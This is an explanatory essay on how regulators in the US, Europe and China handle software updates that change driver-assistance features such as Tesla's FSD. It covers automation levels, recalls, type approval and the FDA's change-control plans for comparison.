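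SAE International uses the term "automated driving system" only for Levels 3 to 5. NHTSA's summary does not specify the level, but a taxi that works only in certain areas and doesn't need anyone ready to take over would be Level 4. Under the rule for prototypes, having a Tesla employee on board to supervise would not make it Level 2 if Tesla designed the system to work without one.

It is hard for buyers to tell from the names that the two systems have different automation levels. The taxis use FSD Unsupervised, according to NHTSA, and customers' cars use FSD (Supervised). Tesla has also advertised that for $99 a month a customer's car becomes "your own @Robotaxi under your supervision". A different name doesn't always mean a different level either, since FSD Beta had the same level as FSD (Supervised).

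If a customer's Model Y speeds near a school, the driver has to notice the sign and slow the car down. A Robotaxi that makes the same mistake has no driver to correct it. An update that only improved the driving would not bring a customer's car up to the Robotaxi's automation level. Tesla would have to release the driver from supervision, at least on certain roads, and accept that the system must catch its own errors.

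### Whether the label should stay the same

Those who favour a stable label argue that drivers need to know whether to watch the road, and that this does not depend on how well the software drives. A Level 2 feature that makes a dangerous mistake once a month needs a driver just as much as one that makes a mistake every hour, because nobody knows when the next one will come. SAE International lists clarity about the driver's role and stable communication among the purposes of the levels. Raising the label with each improvement would suggest to drivers that they could watch the road a little less each time.

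The opposing view is that a stable label hides changes in risk and encourages drivers to apply old expectations to new software. An owner who knows how FSD handles a particular junction may still trust it there after an update changes its behaviour. An owner used to a red alert with a chime may overlook a silent yellow one.

Level 2 remained the correct label through the changes in the first six rows of the table, because the driver had to watch the road before and after each one. The Robotaxi is classified differently because nobody in it has the driver's job. If Tesla had raised the level when it improved how FSD handles yellow lights, it would have misinformed owners about their duty to watch the road.

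The same rows also support much of the objection. The label stayed at Level 2 when updates changed the roads a feature could be used on, weakened an alert, strengthened checks on the driver and introduced new behaviour at junctions, so an owner could not have learned of any of these changes from the label. A correct label also cannot ensure that people act on it. NHTSA suspects that some drivers in the nine poor-visibility crashes it is investigating did not realise that FSD could no longer cope, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

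A crash in Jiangxi Province, China, in October 2025 followed the same pattern. The driver was using an assistance system on an expressway and had been hands-off for about 13 seconds when the car failed to detect a broken-down semi-trailer. The collision killed a family of three. City News Service reports that official investigators named over-reliance and distraction as the primary causes, and describes the market as full of vague promotion. The case shows the danger of treating a driver-assistance feature as if it could drive alone, but it involved no known update, so it is not evidence that a label left unchanged after an update misled anyone.

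The unchanged Level 2 label assumes that a watching driver can step in, but some errors may leave too little time. NHTSA is examining whether FSD's unexpected manoeuvres prevent the driver from supervising it. In some reported incidents, FSD changed into a lane of oncoming traffic with little notice. The agency also had six reports of crashes in which a Tesla with FSD on entered a junction against a red light, and four of those crashes caused injuries. In at least some of the incidents, the car had first come to a complete stop, which would give even an attentive driver reason to think it had recognised the light.

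Complaints and crash reports cannot establish how often this happens or whether a particular update made it more common. They do show that a feature's automation level does not indicate how hard the feature is to supervise. For example, an update could make errors rarer but more sudden, so drivers would still need to supervise the feature but would find it harder to do so.

This is a reason to give drivers more information, but not to change what the level means. If the level reflected both skill and responsibility, a driver who saw it rise could not tell whether the car had improved or they no longer had to watch the road. SAE International supplements the level with the feature's operating conditions, but these would have told drivers about only one of the six updates in the table, the highway extension. Drivers would also need a separate notice of changes to driving behaviour and alerts.

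### When two versions are the same feature

A label has stayed the same only if it still describes the same feature. SAE International defines a feature as a system's "design-specific functionality" at a given level and within particular operating conditions, and allows each feature only one set of conditions. On a strict reading, the update that extended FSD Beta to highways therefore created a new feature under the old name, whereas the renaming did not change the feature. The definition does not specify how much a design can change before it becomes a different one, so it cannot be used to determine whether FSD 12.6 and v14 Lite, which run on the same computer with different neural networks, are one feature or two.

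NHTSA avoids the question by defining the system it is investigating broadly. Its July letter includes all hardware and software versions of FSD Beta and FSD (Supervised) on US public roads. It also includes "Autosteer on City Streets", another name for FSD that is easily confused with the separate Autosteer feature. The investigation covers every Tesla that has ever had the system active in the United States. The agency used a similar definition in 2025 for its investigation of traffic violations, which covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars.

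A broad definition stops a maker from ending an investigation by renaming a feature or replacing its software. It also lets investigators trace a fault that disappears in one version and returns in another. But a crash on old software may reveal little about the current version, and a total for all versions can hide both improvements and declines.

NHTSA therefore asks Tesla to report the FSD version and firmware for every crash, and whether two particular visibility updates were installed. For every relevant modification, Tesla must give its reasons, the versions before and after, and the expected and actual reduction in crashes. It must also state whether it intends to file a recall for the change and, if not, justify that decision. The request also covers changes that Tesla may send to cars within the next 120 days.

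The agency also asked what Tesla means by "regressions", a term that appears often in the company's internal documents on performance. Software engineers generally use the term for something that worked in an earlier version and fails in a later one. If Tesla records regressions by FSD version, it may already have information about changes in risk that customers cannot learn from a feature's automation level.

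## The case for releasing updates freely and correcting defects afterwards

In the United States, Tesla can change how FSD or Autosteer drives without prior approval. Defenders of this arrangement argue that a manufacturer able to repair its whole fleet remotely should release software when it judges the software ready, watch for faults and correct them quickly. If every change needed approval, they say, corrections would also have to wait, and cars with known faults would stay on the road in the meantime. Self-certification already works this way for new cars, and over-the-air updates extend the same approach to cars that people already own.

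### How many cars a fix reaches

Ordinary recalls leave many cars unrepaired. In 2025 NHTSA oversaw nearly 900 recalls of more than 29 million vehicles. Completion rates are usually between 60 and 75 per cent, according to TecnoAndroid's *NHTSA punta sui richiami OTA per riparare le auto senza officina*. At a conference that WardsAuto covered, the agency's recall manager gave rates ranging from 52 per cent in 2021 to 72.9 per cent in 2018. NHTSA (2018) reported an average of 76 per cent for vehicles one to five years old and 56 per cent for those six to ten years old.

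About four in ten owners give inconvenience as a main reason for skipping a recall repair. The repair is free, but the visit may mean taking time off work or arranging childcare. An over-the-air remedy requires no visit, and Tesla's 2023 Autosteer remedy eventually reached 98.8 per cent of the recalled cars.

Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, has made much the same argument. The agency scheduled a workshop on speeding up recalls for 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). Morrison said there that completed repairs matter more than the number of letters sent, and that OTA remedies usually have high completion rates, according to IT之家's *美国 NHTSA 推进车辆召回机制改革，OTA 升级成提升修复率核心路径*. Carmakers repaired 16 per cent of all recalled vehicles remotely in the third quarter of 2025, according to TecnoAndroid.

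In *National AV Safety Forum*, Morrison also repeated the transport secretary's view that the country must not move too fast but "certainly cannot afford to move too slowly". The remark was about automated vehicles rather than Level 2 features.

### The rear-camera recall of 2026

A fault in Tesla's rear-view camera shows how fast a manufacturer can correct a defect. On 10 April 2026, Tesla's firmware engineers learned that one of the company's engineering cars had displayed the rear-view image late. In cars with the Hardware 3 computer, the screen could stay blank for up to 11 seconds if the driver shifted into reverse just after the car powered up. The delay violated the federal standard on rear visibility.

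Tesla stopped releasing the software that day and sent out a corrected version, 2026.8.6.1, the next day. It then spent two weeks working out which cars the fault affected, decided on 27 April that they did not comply with the standard, and reported the recall on 4 May. By then more than 99.92 per cent of the 218,868 cars had the corrected software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026), leaving at most about 175 without it. Tesla knew of 27 warranty claims and two field reports that might relate to the fault, but no crashes.

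Most owners had nothing left to do by the time they could read about Tesla's backup camera recall. Tesla told them in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct Loss of Back Up Camera Feed* that "no service visit is necessary" and that cars with the new version needed no further action. If Tesla had needed approval for the correction, and approval had taken a month, more than 200,000 cars would have kept a fault that the company already knew how to fix.

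However, an update had introduced the fault. Tesla left the space for the cause blank in its filing, but it named the faulty component as software release 2026.8.6 and limited the recall to cars that "are or were operating with a specific software version". It had stopped building Hardware 3 cars in January 2024, so the fault reached cars more than two years old. The freedom to release updates let Tesla correct its mistake within a day of noticing it, but had also let it put that mistake into nearly 219,000 cars.

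The completion rate also overstates how well OTA remedies reach cars in general. Every car in this recall had the fault because it had recently installed an update. The recall therefore excluded cars that rarely connect to the internet and those whose owners keep postponing updates, which are the hardest to reach. The Autosteer remedy had to reach such cars too, and it spread far more slowly.

A blank screen is also unusually easy to recognise as a fault, because the federal standard requires an image and an engineer can see whether there is one. No federal standard specifies how a Level 2 feature should approach a yellow light, and the feature may handle a hundred junctions correctly before it misjudges one. Rajkumar, the Carnegie Mellon professor who doubted the FSD Beta remedy, told Krisher that the software's faults were "not straightforward issues to fix", and that Tesla would have fixed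 them long before if it could.

### The Smart Summon inquiry

Actually Smart Summon lets an owner move a car a short distance with a phone app, in a car park or on private property. Tesla classes it as Level 2 because the owner must supervise the car from outside. NHTSA opened an investigation on 6 January 2025, after one complaint and at least three media reports of cars hitting posts or parked vehicles. NHTSA had also received 12 complaints about the feature's predecessor, Smart Summon. The investigation covered an estimated 2,585,000 cars.

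Tesla sent out six updates while the investigation was open. The first two, on 15 January, improved the car's detection of blocked cameras. Two more followed by the end of the month because the system could still miss blockages from snow or condensation. On 6 February Tesla improved how the car reacts to moving gates, and on 20 November it added object detection from a separate neural network. NHTSA closed the investigation on 3 April 2026 without a recall and noted that owners of the affected cars had received all six updates.

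Defenders of free release think correction should work this way. Tesla sent the first fixes nine days after the investigation opened and improved on them within another fifteen days. If each change had needed a permit, the company would have had a reason to wait and combine them into one update, while cars kept driving with snow-covered cameras.

NHTSA closed the case on narrower grounds, citing how rarely the incidents happened and how little harm they did. It had found 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, in millions of sessions, almost all with minor property damage and none with an injury. The agency added that closing the investigation "does not constitute a finding that a safety-related defect does not exist", and reserved the right to act later.

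NHTSA also did not find that the updates had solved the problem. Four of the six updates dealt with blocked cameras, which the agency linked to only two crashes, and the one about gates responded to a single incident in a garage. Nearly all the incidents happened when the car or the person with the phone failed to detect or respond to something nearby, typically early in a session and without a full view around the car in the app. The November update may have helped with these, but NHTSA's closing summary gives no incident rates from before and after it. The closure supports leaving minor faults for the maker to correct, but it is weak evidence that the corrections worked.

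The investigation also uncovered incidents that NHTSA had not known about. It began with 16, and 142 of the final 159 came from Tesla's data. Tesla had not reported any Summon crashes under the standing order on crashes involving automation features, which applies only to publicly accessible roads. A regulator that acts after an update is released must first learn of the fault, and NHTSA learned most of what it knew here by opening a formal investigation.

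Minor collisions at walking pace, as in the Summon case, are also a poor guide to the risk of a car misreading a junction at speed. In March 2026, the month before it closed that case, NHTSA moved a separate investigation of FSD to engineering analysis, a deeper stage, and expanded it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla ‘Actually Smart Summon’ feature*.

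### The dispute over the word "recall"

Musk accepts that Tesla should fix faults but objects to calling over-the-air fixes recalls. In September 2022, after a recall of about 1.1 million cars, he called NHTSA's terminology "outdated and inaccurate". When the agency announced the FSD Beta recall in February 2023, he wrote that using the word for an over-the-air update was "anachronistic and just flat wrong!" InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Says NHTSA Needs To Stop Calling OTA Updates Recalls* argued that the term harms the brand because readers would imagine 1.1 million cars going back to have a faulty part replaced.

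Sawyer Merritt, a Tesla shareholder, started a petition asking NHTSA to stop classifying OTA updates as recalls and to end paper notices. Teslarati's *This petition urges the NHTSA to stop calling OTA updates ‘recalls’* cited a recall of 2.2 million Teslas whose remedy was to enlarge the lettering of some brake warnings. Letters to owners went out about two months after news of the recall.

Supporters of releasing updates freely have a point about how people hear the word "recall". In May 2026, Fox Business' *Tesla recalls more than 218K vehicles over rearview image issue* reported that Tesla "will issue" an update for the camera fault, but also that more than 99.92 per cent of the cars had already been updated. A hurried reader could easily have concluded that the danger remained.

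In law, though, the maker's duties are the same wherever the repair takes place. The relevant section of the U.S. Code, *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, does not contain the word "recall". A recall consists of the maker's duties to report the defect, notify the owners and provide a free remedy. The maker must also report on its campaign every quarter for eight quarters, then once a year for three years. These duties are as reasonable for a defective software version as for a defective brake hose.

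NHTSA defends the practice by saying that owners need to know about an OTA remedy in case the download fails or the defect persists afterwards. Even in the camera recall, Tesla advised owners whose update would not install to book a service appointment if the problem continued, which an owner unaware of the defect would have little reason to do.

The duty to report did not slow the camera fix either. Tesla sent the fix 23 days before it filed the report and scheduled the owners' letters for 3 July, almost twelve weeks after the fix. In 2024 it also fixed a tyre-pressure warning fault in about 700,000 cars before the formal recall notice, according to IT之家. Type approval can make a maker wait before it changes a car, but a US recall only requires the maker to report the change soon afterwards.

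If a maker believes a defect or a breach of a standard is trivial, it can apply for an exemption. The government must publish a notice and let others comment, then grant the exemption if it decides the matter is inconsequential to safety. For a recall over small lettering, this is a better solution than renaming recalls, because someone other than the maker decides what is trivial.

The complaint about late letters is stronger, and NHTSA partly accepts it. Congress has authorised the agency to change how makers deliver recall notices, and the agency has set out to do so (NHTSA, 2025). Morrison said at the November workshop that the agency was looking for more flexible ways to notify owners, and the agency invited public comments until 5 December. A message on the touchscreen on the day of the fix would serve owners better than a letter two months later, and the maker could send it and still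 meet all its other duties. A new name, such as "safety software notice", would not remove any of those duties either.

### The emergency-light update of 2021

Tesla has also sent out a safety-related update without a recall. In late September 2021, about six weeks after NHTSA began investigating crashes into stationary emergency vehicles, the company updated certain cars to detect flashing emergency lights in the dark. If Autopilot was on when the car detected the lights, it would alert the driver and change speed.

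NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla on 12 October that a maker whose over-the-air update mitigates a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk "is required to timely file an accompanying recall notice". The maker must file within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of the defect.

The agency then asked for much of what a recall report would have contained, and more. Tesla had to provide a chronology of the update's development, including any release in "shadow mode", which generally means that the software runs in the background without controlling the car. It also had to list the incidents that prompted the update, identify the models that received it and explain why other cars could not. For each crash under investigation, NHTSA asked whether the update would have changed the timing or the outcome. Tesla also had to state whether it intended to file a recall and, if not, give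 its technical or legal grounds. Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall* quotes Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, as saying that NHTSA clearly wanted a recall.

Tesla's answer is not public. The investigation file contains only the *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2021), a one-paragraph memo in which NHTSA explains that Tesla requested confidentiality for the entire response and that no public version exists. InsideEVs reported that Tesla had also requested confidentiality for its partial reply to an earlier set of questions in the case. The December 2023 recall that ended the investigation concerned the checks on drivers, not the detection of lights.

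Two publications made the case that Tesla may have made in private. InsideEVs suggested that Tesla could deny there had ever been a defect and say it was improving Autopilot step by step, as it had before. CleanTechnica's *The NHTSA Wants Tesla To Declare A Recall* (2021) pointed out that other makers sold comparable Level 2 features and asked why Tesla should have to issue a recall.

This argument is serious, because a maker that must report a defect whenever it makes a car safer has a reason to leave the car as it is. But this update was hardly a routine improvement. Crashes into emergency vehicles had led NHTSA to investigate whether Autopilot was defective, and Tesla released the update during that investigation.

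Without a recall, the public could not see which incidents had prompted the update or how many cars had it. Owners whose cars could not take the new software lost the most. If Tesla had declared a defect, it would have owed a free remedy for every car with that defect, including those that could not accept the update. Tesla instead released the update as an ordinary improvement, so those owners' cars kept the old behaviour and the owners received no letter telling them so.

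### Who decides what counts as a safety fix

Under the statute, a maker must notify the government when it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect is related to safety. The maker therefore judges its own software first, and a recall's usefulness to outsiders depends on that judgement. A maker that calls a fix an improvement avoids the report to the government, the letters to owners and the bad headlines.

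The camera recall shows that even a maker that files a report can choose the day from which the reporting period is counted. Tesla decided on 27 April that the cars did not comply, 16 days after it had sent the correction, and reported on the fifth working day after that decision. Nothing in the filing suggests bad faith, since Tesla spent those 16 days establishing which cars the fault affected.

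Defenders of the system reply that although the maker decides first, the government can reach its own decision through tests and investigations. After hearing the maker's arguments, it can order the maker to notify owners and remedy the defect. Anyone with an interest can petition for a hearing on whether a maker has met its duty to notify. The words "should have known" also mean that a maker can't escape the deadline by choosing not to look for defects. Makers must also send NHTSA whatever they tell owners or dealers about an update that addresses a defect, even if the defect is unrelated to safety, so the agency should see the fixes that makers do not call recalls.

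In 2021 NHTSA used these powers to challenge the emergency-light update within weeks, but it was already investigating the related crashes. Tesla's rolling-stop function stayed on the road for about fifteen months before the company agreed to remove it. The duty to pass on communications is also limited, because it covers updates that address a defect, and the maker again decides whether there was one. Consumer Reports raised a related concern when it told Congress that the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill on autonomous vehicles, would let makers certify their own safety claims without independent verification.

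As with the rolling stop, Tesla had to report the camera fault but not the release that introduced it. A manufacturer doesn't have to file a report on an update that makes a feature worse until someone notices that it has.

A defender of free release could support requiring carmakers to report more changes without requiring them to ask permission. Tesla would have to tell NHTSA about every change to how a feature drives or supervises the driver, whatever the company called it, but could release the update the same day. NHTSA already demands something close to this for one investigation, in its July 2026 letter about FSD. The agency would no longer depend on the maker to decide which changes to report, and urgent fixes would go out as fast as they do now. So would faulty updates, and drivers would still be the first to encounter them.

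## The case for approval before a feature changes

Supporters of prior approval want someone other than the maker to examine a change before it reaches the road, because a recall can't undo a crash. UN regulations and Chinese rules tie approval to particular software, so a significant change needs a new approval decision. The US medical device regulator can instead approve a plan for future changes, which the maker may then carry out without asking each time.

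### What UN Regulation 156 requires

Type approval was simpler when cars did not change after leaving the factory. In slides on the new rules, Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explained that manufacturers intended to add functions, including driver assistance, to cars already registered. The regulation's purpose was to keep the software on those cars consistent with their approval.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires the maker to run a software update management system, a set of procedures for assessing, recording and delivering updates. An authority audits that system but does not have to approve every update. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check the procedures during that time and withdraw the certificate if they fall short. The regulation also applies to updates that a workshop installs by cable, as the software firm itemis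 points out.

For each update, the maker must identify which cars will receive it, confirm that it suits their hardware and work out which other systems depend on the changed software. The maker must then assess whether the update affects anything the authority approved, including whether entries in the approval documents would need to change, whether the earlier test results would still cover the updated car, and whether any new or altered function affects the approval. If the approval no longer covers the car, the maker needs either a new approval or an extension, which amends the existing one.

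The regulation links approved software to an identification number called an RXSWIN, in which X stands for the relevant UN regulation. The testing company UL gives the example of steering, which falls under Regulation 79, so its number begins with "RX79". The maker keeps a register of the software behind each number, and an inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port. The number has to change when a modification leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval. An update that doesn't affect the approval can keep the old number, so two cars with the same number may run different code.

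The number is also used only where the regulation for a particular system requires it. In April 2026 a UN task force was still discussing how to apply it across the other regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules.

Whether a change needs approval depends on what the approval documents contain, and those contents are only loosely related to risk. *Tesla Hardware 4 Autopilot Approved In Europe* (Dnistran, 2023) lists changes to the Model S and Model X that Tesla submitted in January 2023. They include a new Autopilot computer alongside a support arm for the interior mirror and new rear badges. A retrained network that brakes differently might not appear on such a list if the documents never described its braking in enough detail.

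### What the regulations on driving features add

Regulation 156 covers the process of updating. The regulation for each kind of feature determines what the authority originally examined, and therefore which of the examined properties an update can change.

Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, is the stricter of the two because the driver may stop supervising. The maker has to show that the system responds to traffic on its own, detects when it reaches its limits, gives the driver time to take over and stops the car if nobody does. The car must record when the system was on and when it prompted the driver to take over. The regulation also makes the software identification number compulsory. Mercedes-Benz obtained approval under it for Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system. In December 2024 the German authority approved a version that raised the top speed to 95 km/h, and the company offered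 it free to existing owners, over the air or in a workshop. Top speed is an approved property, so Mercedes needed the authority's decision before sending the software.

For Level 2 features, Regulation 171 combines an audit of the maker's documents with tests on tracks and public roads. Electrek reports that the regulation requires measures to keep drivers from relying too much on the feature, including visual, audible and haptic feedback. The maker must also report safety-critical incidents and submit performance reports at least once a year.

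These requirements cover some changes that a feature's automation level does not reflect. Tesla, for example, toned down FSD's poor-visibility warning in the United States. Under Regulation 171, a maker that did this would have to consider whether the car still met the requirements for warning the driver and whether the earlier tests of its warnings still applied.

### An update to a lane-change function

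Suppose a carmaker sells a Level 2 motorway feature in Europe that suggests lane changes and carries them out once the driver confirms with the indicator. The carmaker prepares an update that corrects a misplaced arrow on the display, retrains the neural network that assesses gaps in traffic, and lets the car change lanes without confirmation.

The maker first lists the computers that the update affects and the cars that have them. It also checks the systems that rely on the same software. Lane changes depend on steering, braking, the indicators and the driver-monitoring camera, so the list is longer than a reader of the release notes would expect. The maker then assesses each change against the approval.

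| Change | Does the approved description change? | Do the earlier tests still apply? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected arrow | No | Yes | The maker records its reasons and may release it |
| Retrained gap judgement | Perhaps not | Doubtful | Depends on the assessment |
| No confirmation by the driver | Yes | No | The maker needs an extension under Regulation 171 |

To get the extension, the maker gives the authority a revised description and its own test results. The authority, or a testing body acting for it, examines them and runs tests. It might check whether the car still waits when another vehicle approaches quickly from behind, and whether a driver who has not asked for a lane change realises one is about to start. If the authority is satisfied, it extends the approval and the maker assigns a new identification number.

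Before installation, the car must check that the software is authentic and that it has enough power to finish. It must also tell the user what the update is for and how it changes the car's functions. If installation fails, the car must return to the earlier version or remain in a safe state. The maker records which cars were due to receive the update, what it affected and whether the maker sought approval. Drivers will get the corrected arrow only when the extension is released, unless the maker releases it separately.

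The retrained gap judgement shows the main weakness of the approval system. The old software may have waited for a three-second gap, while the new software may sometimes accept two seconds. If the approval documents state only that the feature "checks for sufficient space", the maker can argue that the description is still accurate. But the earlier tests used the old network, and nobody can know whether their results hold for the new one without repeating at least some of them.

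Critics say that makers will class such changes as minor, which is possible because the regulation has the maker carry out the first assessment, as in US recalls. The maker must record its reasoning for every update, including those it considers harmless, and the authority can demand the records. This makes an unreasonable classification riskier for the maker but does not prevent one. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed type approval with software that cut emissions properly only during tests, and European authorities did not discover it for years. To catch misclassified updates, an authority would have to select some of the "minor" ones itself and test the cars.

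### The Dutch approval of FSD

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD (Supervised) on 10 April 2026, the first such approval in Europe. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, describes more than 18 months of assessment, with over 1,000 test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe.

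Tesla obtained the approval through an exemption in Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows new technology that does not fit existing requirements. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, says the applicant must show at least an equivalent level of safety. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objected in *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the system's functions appeared to go beyond even the forthcoming amendments to Regulation 171.

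The approval was at first valid only in the Netherlands, though other EU countries could choose to accept it. EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for the vote.

RDW's approval requires Tesla to check any software update to the system with the regulator beforehand, CNA's *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* reported after an interview with RDW's head of type approvals. For now, Tesla must also report on the system every month instead of every year, and RDW can investigate further or impose measures.

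The first condition mattered from the start. RDW had approved version 2026.3.6, but a day before the announcement Musk was already promoting version 15, which he said used a model with ten times as many parameters (the numerical values a network learns in training) as its predecessor (The Next Web, 2026). If the Dutch approval had covered every later version, it would have covered a driving model that RDW had never tested.

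#### The two updates of November 2026

On 3 November RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested. They cut the maximum by which drivers can let the car exceed the speed limit from 50 to 10 per cent. On a French motorway with a 130 km/h limit, this lowers the highest setting from 195 to 143 km/h, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). The margin now returns to zero each time the car starts. The changes also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving on the screen and in the manual. RDW called the changes minor and found that the approval remained valid on the same terms. It did not need to amend the approval document, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026).

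RDW approved a second update on 16 November. It warns inattentive drivers earlier, requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h and makes the driver confirm any maximum speed higher than the one the system has chosen. If the driver looks away during a manoeuvre, the system immediately records a full violation. The update also makes general improvements to the underlying driving model, according to IT之家's *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制*. RDW tested the new version on its track and on public roads and reported no negative or unforeseen effects.

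The cut in the speed margin was easy to approve because it only restricted what drivers could do, and RDW could confirm it by checking a setting. A changed driving model may behave differently at any junction, so "no negative effects" is a much stronger claim about the model update. Its value depends on how many situations the tests covered.

Prior approval clearly gave governments influence over the design. Germany had made its support for EU approval depend on the new name and the 10 per cent limit, and Tesla accepted both. In the United States, where Tesla needed nobody's consent, it had recently relaxed its reminders to drivers, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, even as it made supervision stricter in Europe. Germany's conditions were political demands, however, and may not have been the changes that would prevent the most crashes.

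Even so, approval did not ensure that drivers knew what had changed. IT之家 reported that Tesla delivered the lower speed margin in software version 2026.39.100 without mentioning it in the release notes. Unless Tesla told owners in some other way, this seems to conflict with Regulation 156, which requires the car to inform the user of changes to its functions.

#### How much the Dutch tests can establish

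RDW's case rests partly on data from Tesla. Independent researchers told Reuters that safety figures Tesla had published and given to regulators were misleading, but the Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*). RDW replied that it had used European data, validated how Tesla collected it and run its own tests.

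This answers the charge that RDW simply trusted the maker, but it leaves some doubt about RDW's comparison of recent Teslas without FSD to test vehicles that had it. If trained test drivers drove the test vehicles, part of any difference would come from the drivers.

The 1.8 million kilometres of driving that RDW had before approval is also a small distance for measuring rare crashes. As a rule of thumb, if an event has not occurred in *n* kilometres, its true rate is probably below 3/*n* per kilometre, with 95 per cent confidence. Even if no serious crash occurred in those 1.8 million kilometres, the true rate could still be as high as about one per 600,000 kilometres. By June, almost 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents", in RDW's words. If that phrase covers all serious crashes, the upper limit falls to about one per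 8 million kilometres. Ordinary drivers covered about thirteen times RDW's pre-approval distance in roughly two months, so testing before approval can't replace monitoring afterwards.

RDW's wording became more cautious. In its original announcement, RDW said that strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June it called the system "at least as safe", which is closer to the legal test for the exemption and easier to support with the evidence it had.

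*Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026), which draws on emails that Reuters obtained, reports that Tesla pushed RDW to narrow its review and objected to a €365,000 bill. The sum is small for a company of Tesla's size, but a small maker that updates its software every month might find repeated reviews expensive. An authority that depends on fees from the companies it examines also has to resist their requests for narrower reviews.

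### China's filing and approval rules

In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator told vehicle makers to file over-the-air updates before releasing them. Updates that add or change automated driving functions (Level 3 and above) also need the ministry's approval. If an update changes registered technical parameters, the maker may also have to amend the product's market authorisation.

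China's industry ministry became stricter about driver assistance in April 2025, a few weeks after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi SU7. According to Reuters, the ministry told carmakers to test driver-assistance software sufficiently and to get approval before using remote updates to test or improve it in customers' cars. Since 1 January 2026, new vehicle types have also had to meet a national standard on software updates, GB 44496, which has requirements similar to those of UN Regulation 156.

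Under Regulation 156, a European authority can ask for the records of an update that the maker considers irrelevant to the approval, but it first has to know which update to ask about. China's filing duty addresses this problem because officials receive the filing before the update goes out. The filing is useful only if somebody reads it, and a maker can still describe a large change in a few harmless-sounding words. Filing takes little time when the authority doesn't have to reply, so it need not delay an urgent correction much.

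### How much delay matters

Requiring prior approval could keep known faults on the road for longer, depending on the fix. Under Regulation 156, Tesla could reasonably have argued that its rear-camera correction needed no extension of the approval, because it only restored the image that the authority had approved. The FSD Beta remedy of 2023 changed how the car drove at junctions, so a European authority would have had good reason to test it before release.

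A maker can also switch off or restrict a dangerous function at once and seek approval for the repaired version later. EU law requires makers to take corrective action immediately when a vehicle does not conform to its approval, and to inform the authorities when it poses a serious risk. Disabling the rolling stop, for example, would have needed little testing. Owners would lose a feature they had paid for, sometimes for months, and a maker might hesitate to switch off its main selling point. But for a serious fault, switching the feature off is a better default than leaving it on during the review.

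Delay also does harm when an update is an improvement. In a hypothetical fleet that drives a million kilometres a day, nine updates in ten prevent one crash per million kilometres, and the tenth causes five. A review takes 30 days and catches half of the bad updates. Without a review, the maker takes 60 days to notice a bad one. On average, reviewing an update avoids 0.1 × 0.5 × 5 × 60 = 15 crashes but forgoes 0.9 × 1 × 30 = 27 crashes that the good updates would have prevented. With these invented figures, releasing updates without review results in fewer crashes.

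The result reverses if bad updates go unnoticed for longer. If the maker took 450 days to notice one, about as long as the rolling stop lasted, the review would avoid about 112 crashes, against the same 27. The case for approval is therefore strongest for harmful faults that are slow to show up in complaints and data, such as a car that takes junctions slightly too fast. An obvious fault like the blank camera screen gives much less reason to wait.

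### Approving a plan of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, faced the same conflict with software that learns from data. A manufacturer might want to retrain a diagnostic program several times a year, and a full review each time would be slow. In December 2022 Congress authorized the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

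The FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan contain three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. The modification protocol explains how the maker will manage data, retrain the software, evaluate its performance and deliver the update, with acceptance criteria set in advance. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes might affect one another. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the maker may not release a change under the plan if it fails its criteria.

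A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives an example of which software changes need a new review. Software in an intensive care unit analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to produce fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If the new version achieves this in the agreed tests, the maker can release it without another review. But the maker needs a new review if it finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead and wants to advertise this, because doctors would be using the device for something the FDA had not assessed.

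The EU's AI Act takes a related approach to high-risk AI systems, which include certain safety components. Such a system needs a new conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

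The AI Act leaves more of the judgement to the provider than the FDA does. For many high-risk systems, the provider does the first assessment itself, so nobody else necessarily examines the list of foreseen changes. The FDA has to authorise the plan before the maker can rely on it.

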